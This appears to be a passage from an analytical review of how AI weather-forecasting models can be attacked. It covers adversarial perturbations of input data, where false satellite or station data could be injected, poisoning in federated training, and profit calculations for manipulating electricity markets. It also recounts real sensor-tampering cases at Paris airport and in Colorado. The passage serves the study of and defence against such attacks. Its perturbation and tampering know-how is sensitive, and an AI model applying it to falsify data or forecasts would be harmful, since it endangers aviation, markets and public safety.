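AI models can look robust when the errors in their input are only random. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence* (Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues, 2025) added noise to the starting data of FourCastNetv2, a later NVIDIA model, and forecast the 2018 hurricane 84 hours ahead. It set the noise as a percentage of each variable's standard deviation and ran the model 30 times at each level. With noise of up to 10%, the predicted track stayed close to the real one. The errors grew from 20%, but even at 50% the predicted storm moved in roughly the right direction. The model underestimated the storm's strength at every noise level, including zero.

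The model even turned completely random starting data into smooth and mostly plausible weather within 84 hours. This suggests that it pulls its input toward the kinds of weather it learned in training. This pull removes random noise well, because noise that differs at every grid point looks nothing like weather. It protects less against a perturbation that an attacker has calculated to affect the forecast despite this pull.

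By contrast, when Lizerbram and colleagues added noise with a consistent bias, which shifted the average of the variables, the forecasts became nonsense within a few steps. The smallest shift they tried was 2% of a variable's average. For sea-level pressure, that is a large change, about 20 hectopascals over the whole globe. An attacker would have little use for such a shift, because both it and the resulting forecast would be obvious.

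Some other AI models tolerate noise less well. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) gave several models the same strong noise, equal to one standard deviation. Aurora and SFNO, the design behind FourCastNetv2, removed the noise and returned to realistic weather. Pangu-Weather reduced it but settled into unrealistic patterns, and the noise badly disturbed the forecasts of GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS. The Florence result therefore does not represent AI models in general. The test does not show that AIFS would fail in normal use, because noise this strong is far beyond what a weather service would accept.

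Physics-based models react more strongly than AI models to tiny errors. In the real atmosphere, a tiny disturbance can grow quickly in a thunderstorm and then spread to larger weather systems, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of model in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. The smallest starting differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in the physics-based models, but in the AI models small and large differences grew at the same slower rate. For larger starting differences, the two kinds of model behaved alike.

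Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing effect to training data that leave out small, fast processes. Pangu-Weather has separately trained versions with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, which made it possible to test this explanation. With shorter steps, small errors grew more like they do in a physics-based model, but the useful range of the forecast fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Leaving out these processes makes AI forecasts accurate and also seems to make them less sensitive to tiny errors.

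Evidence on the newer AI ensembles is less clear. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them with ECMWF's physics ensemble, using forecasts from a single day in June 2021. Over thousands of kilometres, the differences between members grew at realistic rates. At about 400 km, the members of AIFS ENS, GenCast and FourCastNet 3 already differed as much as those of the physics ensemble at the first forecast step, so there was little further growth to observe. Only NeuralGCM, a hybrid of AI and physics, started with much smaller differences at that scale, and they did not grow as expected. The AI ensembles got their spread from random noise inside the model, so the comparison does not directly measure how they respond to altered input.

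All of these tests use random differences, whereas an attacker would choose them deliberately. An attacker's perturbation also doesn't need to be tiny, because it can hide within the normal error of the analysis. It may therefore be large enough that AI and physics-based models respond to it similarly. The slower growth of tiny errors in an AI model might even help the attacker, since fewer unplanned differences would grow large enough to interfere with the planned one.

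None of these studies made a fair comparison, which would search for the most damaging perturbation of a given size in each kind of model. Such a search is possible in principle for physics-based models. The meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed in 2002 that small, carefully designed perturbations might steer the real weather, and others have since explored the idea with physics-based models, as *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) recounts. These calculations are slow and need a lot of computing power. AI models are certainly easier to attack, because their gradients take little computation and their parameters are often public, but it remains unknown whether a perturbation of the same size can distort their forecasts more.

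### Model flaws and the atmosphere's own sensitivity

A perturbation can redirect a forecast for two reasons. The real atmosphere might respond to the same change in the same way, in which case the model is making a sound forecast from a false starting point, and any other good model would make a similar mistake. Or the perturbation might exploit a flaw in one model, in which case the real atmosphere, and perhaps other models, would hardly react to the same change.

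Ueyama and colleagues examined this distinction because they want to know whether people could one day weaken dangerous rainfall, and a perturbation that changes only the model's forecast is useless for that. They tried to reduce the rain in GenCast's forecasts of all 219 events in 2022 that exceeded their threshold for extreme rain. They compared their own method with the attack by Imgrund and colleagues, which they restricted to changing temperature and wind in a single atmospheric state, 12 hours before the target time.

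Even in this restricted form, the attack removed 95% of the forecast rain in the target areas, which independently confirms that the method works on GenCast. But the results looked physically wrong. In cases in India and Mozambique, the rain vanished without increasing anywhere nearby. The largest changes to wind and temperature were high in the atmosphere, although heavy rain of this kind forms mainly in the lower and middle layers. Imgrund and colleagues had found the false sequence of events plausible for the hidden cyclone in their own experiments, so whether an altered forecast looks plausible may depend on the case and on who examines it.

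Ueyama and colleagues' method nudges GenCast while the model is removing noise, instead of adding arbitrary changes to the grid, so the altered state stays close to the weather GenCast would normally produce. When strong enough to bring every extreme value below the threshold, the method removed 80% of the rain and moved some of it to neighbouring areas. It caused about a fifth as much error in the rest of the world as the attack did.

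They then gave the altered states to GraphCast, which has a different design from GenCast. In the three cases they show, the attack's perturbations reduced the forecast rain in India and Brazil, but not enough in Japan. Their own method worked in India and Brazil and partly in Japan. An attack that exploited only a peculiarity of GenCast should have failed in all three cases. But success with GraphCast does not prove that the real atmosphere would respond, because both models learned from ERA5 and could share the same flaws.

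Froelich and Engelke's attacks on GraphCast moved the forecast cyclones as intended but also left physical traces. The temperature, pressure and wind around the storms lacked realistic sharp contrasts. The attacks worsened the blurring common in AI forecasts, even in a version of GraphCast that other researchers had adjusted to preserve fine detail.

Liu, Huang and Lall (2026), in *Instability-Aware Perturbations of Extreme Events in an AI Weather Foundation Model*, instead look for places where small differences in the atmosphere grow quickly. They add heat at those places in Microsoft's Aurora model to imitate cloud seeding. In one case study, this reduced a storm's peak intensity at landfall and slowed the build-up of rain. The choice of perturbation has a physical basis, but the study tested only Aurora's response, not the real atmosphere's.

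Ueyama and colleagues name a test with an NWP model as the next step. The test requires more than copying the altered grid into that model, because NWP needs wind, temperature and pressure to be in balance at the start, and a perturbation that upsets this balance may quickly fade. If it faded, the physics-based forecast would stay close to the truth, and a weather service that runs both kinds of model would have a reason to investigate the disagreement. If it grew, both forecasts would be wrong in the same way, and their agreement would make the false forecast more convincing.

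## Who could alter the data, and by how much

In the experiments described so far, the attacker can already change the model's input. A real attacker would first have to get false values into a weather service's data, or else alter the finished forecast. Mahendran and colleagues note that weather services normally secure, check and monitor their incoming data, so tampering would typically require breaching hardware, transmissions or software centres.

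### Points of access

A single weather station is the easiest data source to reach. After the suspicious readings at the Paris airport, the French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint about tampering, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). But one station has little influence on a global forecast, because data assimilation weighs its reading against a short-range forecast and nearby measurements.

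Nearby measurements offer less protection if someone alters many stations at once. If every thermometer in a region read half a degree too high, no single reading would stand out from its neighbors. The people best placed to do this are those who run a station network or the computers that collect its reports.

A satellite operator could alter its own data without breaking into any system. Imgrund and colleagues list operators in the United States, China, India, Japan, Taiwan and Europe. By their count, US agencies run 49 of the satellites that contribute to global data assimilation, European agencies 14 and Chinese agencies 3. Some operators could therefore alter data from far more satellites than the one that the GenCast attack assumes, and could keep the true data for their own forecasters. There is no public evidence that any operator has done so.

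An outsider could try to interfere with a satellite, its transmissions or the ground systems that handle its data. On the ground, the data pass through the networks of several organisations, where most of the documented breaches happened.

Someone who can change the finished forecast doesn't have to compute gradients or stay within a noise budget. The attacker could be an employee of a weather service, a broadcaster or a company that resells forecasts, or an intruder in their systems. Imgrund and colleagues report that earlier studies of attacks on renewable energy forecasts assumed access to the forecasts or to past records of energy production. The false forecast would reach only people who use the altered copy, and anyone could expose it by comparing that copy with the original.

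The known incidents at this stage are interruptions. OODA Loop's *Weather Channel Knocked Off-Air in Dangerous Precedent* describes how malicious software forced a US television channel to replace live coverage with prerecorded content for 90 minutes. Mahendran and colleagues also mention an attempted denial-of-service attack, which tries to overload a system with traffic. Such an attack can delay a forecast but can't change its contents.

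### Past breaches of weather agencies

The best-documented intrusion happened at NOAA in September 2014. PBS's *Chinese hackers breach U.S. weather system* (2014), which draws on The Washington Post, reports that hackers entered through a web server connected to many of the agency's computers. Security teams sealed off data used for disaster planning, aviation and shipping, and long-range forecasts became less accurate. In a statement quoted by eWeek, NOAA said the resulting maintenance had not prevented it from delivering forecasts to the public. Both accounts may be correct, since a weather service can still publish forecasts made with less data. The Post blamed hackers in China, but NOAA did not say who was responsible.

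Officials did not report the problem until 20 October. The inspector general of the Commerce Department, NOAA's parent agency, learned of it only on 4 November, according to The Week's *Chinese hackers attack National Weather Service*.

The intruders may have had little interest in the weather. Jacob Olcott, a cybersecurity consultant cited in The Week, thought the breach probably had less to do with manipulation. According to Nextgov's *Another U.S. Satellite Hack Traced to China* (2014), the intruders may have wanted to use NOAA's trusted connections to get into bigger agencies.

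Nextgov also describes two earlier cases. In 2013 someone stole NOAA satellite data from a contractor's personal computer, and the agency could not investigate because the contractor's employee refused to hand over the computer. In 2011 a US government commission reported successful interference with American Earth observation satellites, and federal officials suspected Chinese hackers.

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General warned NOAA about its security before the 2014 breach. The office's July 2014 audit report, *Significant Security Deficiencies in NOAA's Information Systems Create Risk*, covered four systems in the agency's satellite and data service. It followed up in 2016 with *Successful Cyber Attack Highlights Longstanding Deficiencies in NOAA's IT Security Program*.

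Intruders have reached networks close to the satellite data, but none of these accounts describes an altered measurement. To alter data usefully, an intruder would have to stay unnoticed, understand how the measurements enter the forecast and change them before the service uses them. The 2014 breach harmed forecasts because NOAA cut off the data after noticing the intrusion.

### The estimate for a single satellite

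Imgrund and colleagues argue that one satellite would be enough for their attack. They could not determine how much any particular satellite contributes to the analysis, so they estimated an average. About 100 satellites supply ECMWF's data assimilation, so the average satellite accounts for about 1% of the total observation error. They used background error as a cautious substitute for observation error because it is usually smaller. They set the noise budget at 0.25% of the standard deviation of background error, to allow for a satellite with less influence than average.

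The size of the background error was estimated by running GenCast one step ahead from past states of the atmosphere, comparing each forecast with the ERA5 state that followed, and averaging the result over the whole globe. The attacker's budget for changing the data is therefore the same over Germany as over the South Pacific, although Germany has many more instruments whose readings would contradict a false value.

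The count of 100 satellites may be too high. It comes from the documentation for ERA5, a record that goes back decades, so it may include satellites that no longer work. ECMWF says it currently uses about 90 satellite instruments, and one satellite often carries several. With fewer satellites, each one's average share would be above 1%, which would make the estimate more conservative than it looks.

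A bigger difficulty is what the 0.25% measures. Independent errors add as squares, so if the background error has standard deviation σ_b and the perturbation has standard deviation ε, the total noise is

√(σ_b² + ε²).

If ε is 0.25% of σ_b, as the description of the budget suggests, the total noise rises by only about 0.0003%. But the paper's charts show the budget as an "increase in noise" of up to 0.25%. For the total to rise by that much, ε would have to be about 7% of σ_b, 28 times the 0.25% figure.

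The larger figure fits the results better. Imgrund and colleagues' statistical test for excess noise detected false temperatures made by DP-Attacker, an older method, 46% of the time, even though that method needed less than the full 0.25% on average. Chance alone changes the measured noise in a sample of ten million values by about 0.02%, so no such test could have detected a rise of 0.0003%.

The difference matters for someone who controls one satellite. Suppose the short forecast is typically wrong by 1 °C and the satellite's reading gets 1% of the weight in the analysis.

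- With ε at 0.25% of the background error, the attacker has to shift the analysis by 0.0025 °C, which takes a false reading of 0.25 °C.
- With ε at 7%, the shift is 0.07 °C and the false reading has to be 7 °C, which quality control would probably reject.

A satellite's data get more weight where it has just passed over and few other instruments have measured. At a weight of 10%, falsifying its readings by 0.7 °C would be enough to cause even the larger shift. The claim that one satellite suffices therefore depends on weights that Imgrund and colleagues did not measure. The claim is plausible for some places but doubtful for the whole globe at once.

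### Fewer than 0.1% of the measurements

Imgrund and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements. In their experiments, however, the attacker is allowed to change every value in both of GenCast's input states, more than ten million in total, by a small amount each. The 0.1% seems to come from the increase in noise, which does not measure how many values were changed. On average, false extremes of wind and temperature required a noise increase of about 0.08%, and false extremes of rain required less than 0.05%.

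An attacker who changed only 0.1% of the values would alter about 10,000 of them, and could change each by about 32 times ε within the budget. If ε is 7% of the background error, a change of that size would be more than twice the typical background error and much easier to notice. Imgrund and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

A satellite in a polar orbit passes over each point about twice a day, so it can reach the whole grid. But its operator can't choose each value separately. GenCast's input has about 80 values at every grid point, including temperature, humidity and wind at many heights. A satellite sounder records radiation from thick layers of air, and data assimilation estimates the individual values. Someone who altered one satellite's readings could therefore produce only some of the patterns that the attack can add to the grid.

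### What data assimilation would do to the pattern

Imgrund and colleagues altered the finished analysis, so they did not test what data assimilation would do to the attacker's pattern. Assimilation shrinks a false value and spreads it to neighbouring points, which would blur fine detail. The attack could lose much of its effect if it depends on that detail, but would lose less if it depends on broad patterns.

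Imgrund and colleagues argue that statistical corrections made after the forecast are unlikely to help, because they would start from a forecast that is already false. This is reasonable for corrections that remove a model's usual biases, since a false storm is not one of them. But it leaves open whether the pattern of altered data would reach the model.

Their stronger reply is that the gap would disappear with models that forecast directly from observations, such as ECMWF's prototype AI-DOP. Attackers could then tailor their changes to the measurements they can alter, and spread those changes over the 30 hours of data that AI-DOP uses.

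Such a model would also allow a proper test of the single-satellite claim. Researchers could alter one satellite's readings, leave the others unchanged and measure how far the forecast moved. Until someone does this, direct-observation models suggest that the attack could become easier, but do not show that altering one satellite's readings is enough.

### Knowing the model and the coming weather

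The attack needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's parameters, which is easy to get as long as developers publish their models. Without it, an attacker would have to try changes on the running system and see how they affected the forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that this would take 1,000 tries, which is very low for attacks of this kind. A model with a 12-hour step allows two tries a day, so 1,000 would take 500 days. The weather would also be different each time, which would make it hard to tell what a change had done.

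The attacker could instead look for one perturbation that works in many weather situations, or train a copy of the model on its published forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues expect copying to be slow, because the attacker can't choose the inputs. The attacker might also be able to use a similar open model in place of a copy, since some perturbations that Ueyama and colleagues calculated for GenCast also worked on GraphCast. Keeping its model secret therefore wouldn't necessarily protect a weather service.

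The attacker also has to predict the two states that GenCast will receive. Imgrund and colleagues suggest predicting them from the two preceding states, which would make the later one a 24-hour forecast. Such forecasts are good, but the experiments used the true states, so the results do not show how much forecast errors would weaken the attack. The effect would probably be largest when a storm is developing quickly, which is when someone might most want to hide it.

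### Keeping the forecast false

An attacker trying to hide a hurricane in several consecutive forecasts would need a new perturbation for each. Each perturbation would have less time than the last to grow before the storm arrived, so it might have to be larger.

Imgrund and colleagues point out that persistent tampering could also help the attacker, because each analysis starts from a short forecast that contains earlier errors. In the thermometer example, suppose the reading and the short forecast have equal weight, and someone keeps the reading 1 °C too high. The first analysis is then 0.5 °C too warm. If each short forecast carries the previous analysis's error forward unchanged, the second analysis is 0.75 °C too warm and the third 0.875 °C.

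The false reading also looks less suspicious over time. Quality control checks the difference between the reading and the short forecast, and that difference falls from 1 °C to 0.5 °C and then to 0.25 °C. An attacker could therefore start with smaller changes and let them accumulate.

In a real system, correct measurements from other instruments would keep reducing the error in the analysis. The error would also move with the wind and change shape, so the attacker would have to predict where it would go. Imgrund and colleagues did not test a continuous attack, and it is unclear whether the benefit to the attacker would outweigh the added risk of discovery.

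### Poisoned training data

An attacker could alter the historical data a model learns from instead of today's measurements. Mahendran and colleagues consider this "quite impractical" for weather models. The attacker would need access to the training data, and the changes would affect only models trained afterwards. Most models also learn from well-documented records such as ERA5, where others could easily find an alteration. Mahendran and colleagues see more risk in systems that developers retrain continuously.

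The risk is different in federated learning, where several institutions train a model together without showing each other their data. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting parameters to a central server. The server averages them and returns the result for another round. Nobody else can check the data a participant used.

Chichifoi, Merizzi and Colajanni (2025) simulated such a system in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning for Temperature Forecasting*. They used European temperature data for 2015 to 2020 and divided the area into nine squares, one for each participant. A small neural network predicted the temperature three hours ahead from the current temperature and the temperature three hours earlier. They poisoned the data of one, three or five participants, either from the start of training or from halfway through.

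Their first attack makes the whole forecast too cold. An honest participant trains the model to minimise the squared difference between its prediction ŷ and the true temperature *y*. A poisoned participant instead minimises

‖ŷ − (*y* − 2)‖²

so its copy learns to predict temperatures 2 °C below the truth. The second attack adds a patch of extreme heat, about 45 °C, to one corner of the poisoned participant's training maps. The patch covers about a tenth of the square.

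Chichifoi and colleagues also tried a defence called the trimmed mean, in which the server discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging the rest. The table shows the mean squared error of the forecasts, in square degrees, when the poisoning began at the start of training.

| Attack | Poisoned participants, out of nine | Ordinary average | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.12 | 4.39 |
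| Forecast 2 °C too cold | 1 | 7.74 | 4.68 |
| Forecast 2 °C too cold | 3 | 8.60 | 4.30 |
| Forecast 2 °C too cold | 5 | 8.25 | 4.35 |
| Patch of heat | 1 | 4.27 | 15.81 |
| Patch of heat | 3 | 4.74 | 33.35 |
| Patch of heat | 5 | 22.17 | 22.42 |

With ordinary averaging, a single poisoned participant made the forecasts 1.88 °C too cold on average. The patch of heat had little effect until five participants were poisoned, when the error rose to more than five times its normal level and some regional forecasts became over 3.5 °C too warm. The trimmed mean stopped the cold bias but made the patch attack much worse when one or three participants were poisoned. Chichifoi and colleagues think the patch is hard to distinguish from natural differences between regions, so the server keeps the false parameters and discards those from honest participants.

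Some of these numbers are hard to explain. If one participant in nine aims for a bias of 2 °C and the server takes a plain average, the resulting bias should be about 0.2 °C, not the reported 1.88 °C. It is also strange that the trimmed mean worked against five poisoned participants, because discarding extreme values should not remove a majority.

The abstract's figure of 1.7 °C for a single participant appears to come from a run with a reported average bias of 1.75 °C and an average absolute error of 1.60 °C. These can't both be right, because the average absolute error can't be smaller than the bias. The same error figures also appear for one of the patch attacks, so someone may have copied them into the wrong row. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on its numbers.

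ECMWF trained AIFS on ERA5 and its own analyses, so this attack does not apply to it directly. It would matter if weather services began to train shared models on their own private data. Even then, this kind of poisoning produces a lasting bias rather than a false storm on a chosen day. Forecasters would soon notice if a forecast was always 2 °C colder than their thermometer readings.

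## Economic harm through wind and temperature data

A trader could profit from a much smaller error than a lasting bias of 2 °C, and might need it for only a day. The electricity market is the clearest example. Wind farms produce more in stronger wind, and people use more power when it is very hot or very cold, so a false forecast of wind or temperature can change the price.

### How a wrong wind forecast costs money

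Wind farm owners usually sell electricity before their turbines produce it. In much of Europe, the main sale is a day-ahead auction, held around midday and covering the whole of the next day. Owners use a wind forecast to estimate how much electricity they will produce, and offer that amount.

On the day itself, the grid operator has to keep production equal to consumption at every moment. It pays some power plants to provide reserve power, which means standing by to change their output at short notice. Companies that deliver more or less than they sold pay imbalance charges for the difference.

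Turbines magnify errors in the wind forecast. The power of the wind that passes through a turbine's rotor is

*P* = ½ρ*Av*³

where ρ is the density of the air, *A* is the area that the blades sweep and *v* is the wind speed. The speed is cubed because faster air carries more energy per kilogram (in proportion to *v*²) and more kilograms of it arrive each second (in proportion to *v*). A turbine captures only part of this power, but its output also rises with roughly the cube of the wind speed until it reaches its maximum, at what engineers call the rated speed. Below that speed, a wind forecast that is 10% too low reduces the expected output by about 27%, because 0.9³ is 0.729.

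Suppose the turbines in a region can produce 1,000 MW and have a rated speed of 12 metres per second. The wind will blow at 8 metres per second for 12 hours, but a false forecast puts it at 7.2.

True output: 1,000 × (8/12)³ ≈ 296 MW

Expected output: 1,000 × (7.2/12)³ = 216 MW

The owners sell about 80 MW too little for 12 hours, or about 960 MWh in total. They can still sell this surplus, but probably for less, because nobody planned for it. If they get €40 per MWh less than the day-ahead price, they lose about €38,500.

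The same error in the other direction costs the owners more. If the forecast is 8.8 metres per second, they sell 394 MW and fall short by 98 MW. They have to pay for the missing electricity, about 1,180 MWh. If it costs €40 per MWh more than they sold it for, they lose about €47,000.

These losses depend on the weather that day. At 15 metres per second the turbines run at full output, and a forecast of 13.5 still predicts full output. At 4 metres per second they produce so little that a 10% error in the wind speed changes the predicted output by only 10 MW. An attacker would cause the largest losses on a day when the true wind is a little below the rated speed.

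The owners may also discover the error before delivery, because new forecasts appear after the auction. They can then use an intraday market to correct the amount they have sold. If the owners in the first example sold half their surplus there at a discount of only €10 per MWh, their loss would fall to about €24,000.

### Who loses and who could gain

When the forecast underestimates the wind, the auction price tends to rise because more expensive plants seem necessary. Companies that buy electricity pay too much, and gas plant owners earn more. Wind farm owners lose money on their surplus, but the higher price for what they did sell makes up for part of the loss.

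A trader who knew that the forecast was false could sell electricity at the auction and buy it back at a lower price once the wind picked up. If the false forecast raised the auction price by €5 per MWh and the trader sold 500 MW for 12 hours, the profit would be €30,000. The profit depends on how far the price moves and how much the trader sells, and doesn't depend directly on the wind farms' loss.

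That is a small reward for an attack that may require control of a satellite's data. A false forecast for a whole country would be worth more to the attacker. With 20,000 MW of turbines instead of 1,000, the owners' loss in the first example would be about €770,000, and the price would probably move further. But the price moves only if many companies believe the forecast, so the attacker would have to alter one that most of the market relies on.

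Ordinary forecast errors also make the trade risky. Suppose errors in the wind forecast follow a bell curve with no bias and a standard deviation of 1.5 metres per second. If an attacker lowers the forecast by 0.8 metres per second, the actual wind will be stronger than forecast on about 70% of days instead of 50%. On the other 30%, the wind will be weaker than the false forecast, and the trader will probably lose money.

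Repeating the attack would make a profit more likely, but it would also leave evidence. Over 30 attacks, chance alone would typically produce an average error of about 0.27 metres per second, so an average of 0.8 would stand out to anyone who checked the forecasts for that region. An attacker could choose the days irregularly to make the pattern harder to find, but would then profit more slowly.

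### Earlier attacks on energy forecasts

Researchers attacked energy forecasts several years before anyone attacked GenCast. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, targeted three models that predict electricity use, known as the load. They altered the models' temperature inputs by at most 1 °F (0.6 °C) in one test and 5 °F (2.8 °C) in another. They tried to raise the load forecast for 150 hours and then lower it for another 150, and the forecast moved in the intended direction in both periods. Attempts to lower the forecast usually caused larger percentage errors than attempts to raise it.

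*Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) reports that changing temperature data by up to 1 °F moved Switzerland's load forecast by more than 500 MW at some hours, and changes of up to 5 °F moved it by more than 1,200 MW. Switzerland uses roughly 7,000 MW on average, so 500 MW is about 7% of its demand. The altered temperatures still looked similar to the real ones.

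The attack on the Swiss forecast estimated the gradient instead of calculating it from the model's parameters, and it worked about as well as attacks with white-box access. Keeping a load model secret may therefore do little to protect a power company if an attacker can test inputs on it. An attacker would have far fewer chances to test inputs on a global weather model.

Real demand is also sensitive to temperature. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature*, writes that one extra degree Fahrenheit on a hot summer day can raise a city's demand by hundreds of megawatts. Arranging the extra generation a day ahead can save tens of thousands of dollars. Part of the effect in the Swiss test may therefore be the load model responding sensibly to a false temperature, rather than a flaw in the model. If so, a better load model would not solve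 the problem, because it would still use the wrong temperature.

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on two models that convert wind forecasts into expected power output. The first used a type of neural network common in image recognition to predict Germany's total output from maps of forecast wind speed, and it was very susceptible. The second used a network for sequences to predict the output of individual wind farms from a series of forecast wind speeds, and it was fairly robust. The difference may be partly because a map contains many more values than a short series, so an attacker can combine more small changes, but the two networks also work differently.

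The success of such an attack is harder to judge than that of an attack on an image classifier, whose label is either right or wrong. An attacker who wants a forecast of 216 MW and gets 220 has almost succeeded. Heinrich and colleagues therefore proposed a measure of robustness for targeted and semi-targeted attacks.

In all this work, the attacker alters the data entering one power company's model. The company's competitors would still have the unaltered forecast, so the market price might hardly change. None of these experiments traces the effect of an altered observation on electricity prices.

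### Small errors and the attack on GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues say that attackers could cause economic harm by altering regional wind forecasts, but they tested only extreme changes, not the modest ones that a power trader would want. With the largest noise budget, they raised the forecast wind speed by 30.7 metres per second, averaged over 12 hours. A power company's staff would probably check other forecasts before believing one that extreme.

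A change of 0.8 metres per second is about 38 times smaller, so it might need much less noise. It would also be hard to distinguish from an ordinary forecast error. But the trader needs a precise change more than a large one. When Imgrund and colleagues tried to hide the European heatwave of 2006, the attack lowered the forecast temperatures far too much, to between 5 and 10 °C around the North Sea. They suggest that aiming for a particular temperature would avoid this, but they do not report how close the attack can get to a chosen value.

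Another difference is that the attack targeted the wind 10 metres above the ground, whereas the rotor of a large turbine is centred roughly 100 metres up. Winds at the two heights usually rise and fall together, but their ratio changes with the time of day and the weather. A trader who cared about an error of 10% would have to account for these changes.

The experiments therefore make a profitable wind attack plausible but don't demonstrate one. Real cases of people tampering with weather data for money are much simpler.

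### The false temperatures at Charles de Gaulle airport

Polymarket is an online prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. In April 2026 it offered contracts on each day's highest temperature in Paris and settled them using readings from Météo-France's automatic station at Charles de Gaulle airport.

On the evening of 6 April, the temperature at the station suddenly rose by about 4 °C. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that it reached 22 °C after averaging 18 °C that afternoon. One Polymarket user won $14,000 by betting on 22 °C. Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, noticed and reported the spike.

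The temperature reading jumped again on 15 April. It had peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9 °C, then rose to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, according to station data that Insurance Journal describes. The humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time.

NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that a Polymarket user called "xX25Xx" had bet $119 that the day's maximum would be above 18 °C and made a profit of $21,398. The bet was 20 times the user's typical bet. A payout of that size means that traders had put the chance of winning at only about 0.55%. Most of them evidently thought that the day's maximum was already settled.

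Several groups noticed the anomaly independently. Infoclimat flagged the second spike too, and traders and meteorologists questioned the readings in a weather forum. The French analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the rise. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who heads the weather company HD Rain, was watching the station because his firm certifies insurance policies that pay out automatically when the weather there meets certain conditions.

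The drop in humidity is consistent with a heat source near the sensor. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, so heating air without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity. A rise from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C would reduce a relative humidity of 60% to about 44%. A natural burst of warm, dry air could have a similar effect, but it should also have reached other stations.

Météo-France examined the sensor data, inspected the station and filed a complaint for tampering with an automated data processing system. The Connexion's *Are French weather forecasts being manipulated as part of a betting scam?* notes that the agency did not officially link the tampering to Polymarket. That link comes from the timing and size of the bets, which journalists and other traders discovered. On 19 April, Polymarket began using a station at another Paris airport, Le Bourget.

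The evidence that someone interfered with the sensor is strong, but nobody has publicly proved who did it or how. Forum users suggested a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, and many news reports repeated the idea. The winning bettor deleted their Polymarket account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. This is suspicious, but a trader who was just lucky might also want to avoid the attention. It is also unclear whether the same person caused both spikes.

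The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave the case to OFAC, the French police office for cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, France's gambling regulator. On 16 July, ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket for promoting illegal gambling, and it cited the weather bets as an example of bets that appeared to be rigged. At the end of August, Météo-France said the investigation was still going on, according to Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026).

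Whoever caused the spikes falsified a measurement rather than a forecast. The contract depended on the highest reading from one instrument on one day, so a few minutes of false data were enough to change the result, even if no forecasting model received the readings or data assimilation would have rejected them. A brief disturbance can raise the day's maximum but not lower it, because lowering it would require keeping the sensor cool throughout the warmest hours.

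The spikes could nevertheless have affected people who had nothing to do with the bets. Pilots and air traffic controllers rely on the station's readings for take-offs and landings, and Hallali warned that errors in them can be dangerous. Someone who only wants to win a bet can therefore create a physical risk.

### Rain gauges and crop insurance

A case in Colorado went further in court, and two farmers were sentenced to federal prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*). The US government funds crop insurance that pays farmers when less rain falls than usual. Between July 2016 and June 2017, Patrick Esch, Ed Dean Jagers and others covered or damaged rain gauges in the southeast of the state so that the records would show too little rain. Some of the gauges belonged to NOAA, and the National Weather Service operated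 them.

Both men pleaded guilty. Esch received two months in prison and Jagers six. They had to pay $3.1 million in restitution and agreed to pay another $3.5 million to settle civil claims. In the settlement, they admitted nothing beyond what they had admitted in their guilty pleas.

This fraud was much cruder than an attack on an AI model, but it lasted far longer than the spikes in Paris. The local weather office could see that something was wrong with its gauges. The Colorado Sun (2024) reports that its director, Jennifer Stark, was bewildered until crop insurance fraud investigators phoned the office. A whistleblower also sued under a law that gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers. The whistleblower has since died, and the estate was to receive about $500,000.

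The Paris case came to light faster than the Colorado case, probably because different people were losing money. In Paris, every winning bet had a loser on the other side, and some of those losers were weather enthusiasts who checked the readings the same evening. In Colorado, the money came from a public insurance programme, whose staff had no reason to check a particular rain gauge on a particular day. A false wind forecast would be more like the Paris case, because power traders who lose money on a forecast want to know why.

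### How weather betting changes the incentive

People tried to profit from false weather records long before prediction markets existed. In the 1910s and 1920s, gambling syndicates in large American cities ran lotteries based on the official temperature. The one in Albany sold 20,000 tickets a day. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that gamblers in St. Louis and elsewhere offered government weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly record.

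Today anyone with an internet connection can place such a bet. Kalshi, an American prediction market, says that trading in its weather and climate contracts rose by 500% in a year and is on track to reach $1.1 billion annually. Claims Journal reports that farmers use some of these contracts to protect themselves against heatwaves. Some prediction markets also take bets on wildfires, and Paddison (2026) reports in *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets* that experts fear this could lead to disaster. Someone who bets on a fire could start one, which would be easier than falsifying a satellite's data.

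But an attacker can win only as much as other people have staked on the same contract. The Paris contracts for 6 and 15 April attracted about $1.4 million in bets in total, with more than twice the usual volume on each day, and the two reported wins came to roughly $35,000 combined. That is far more than the cost of a hairdryer, if that was the tool, but it would not cover the cost of an attack on a weather model. Larger markets would allow larger wins but would also attract more traders who study the data closely.

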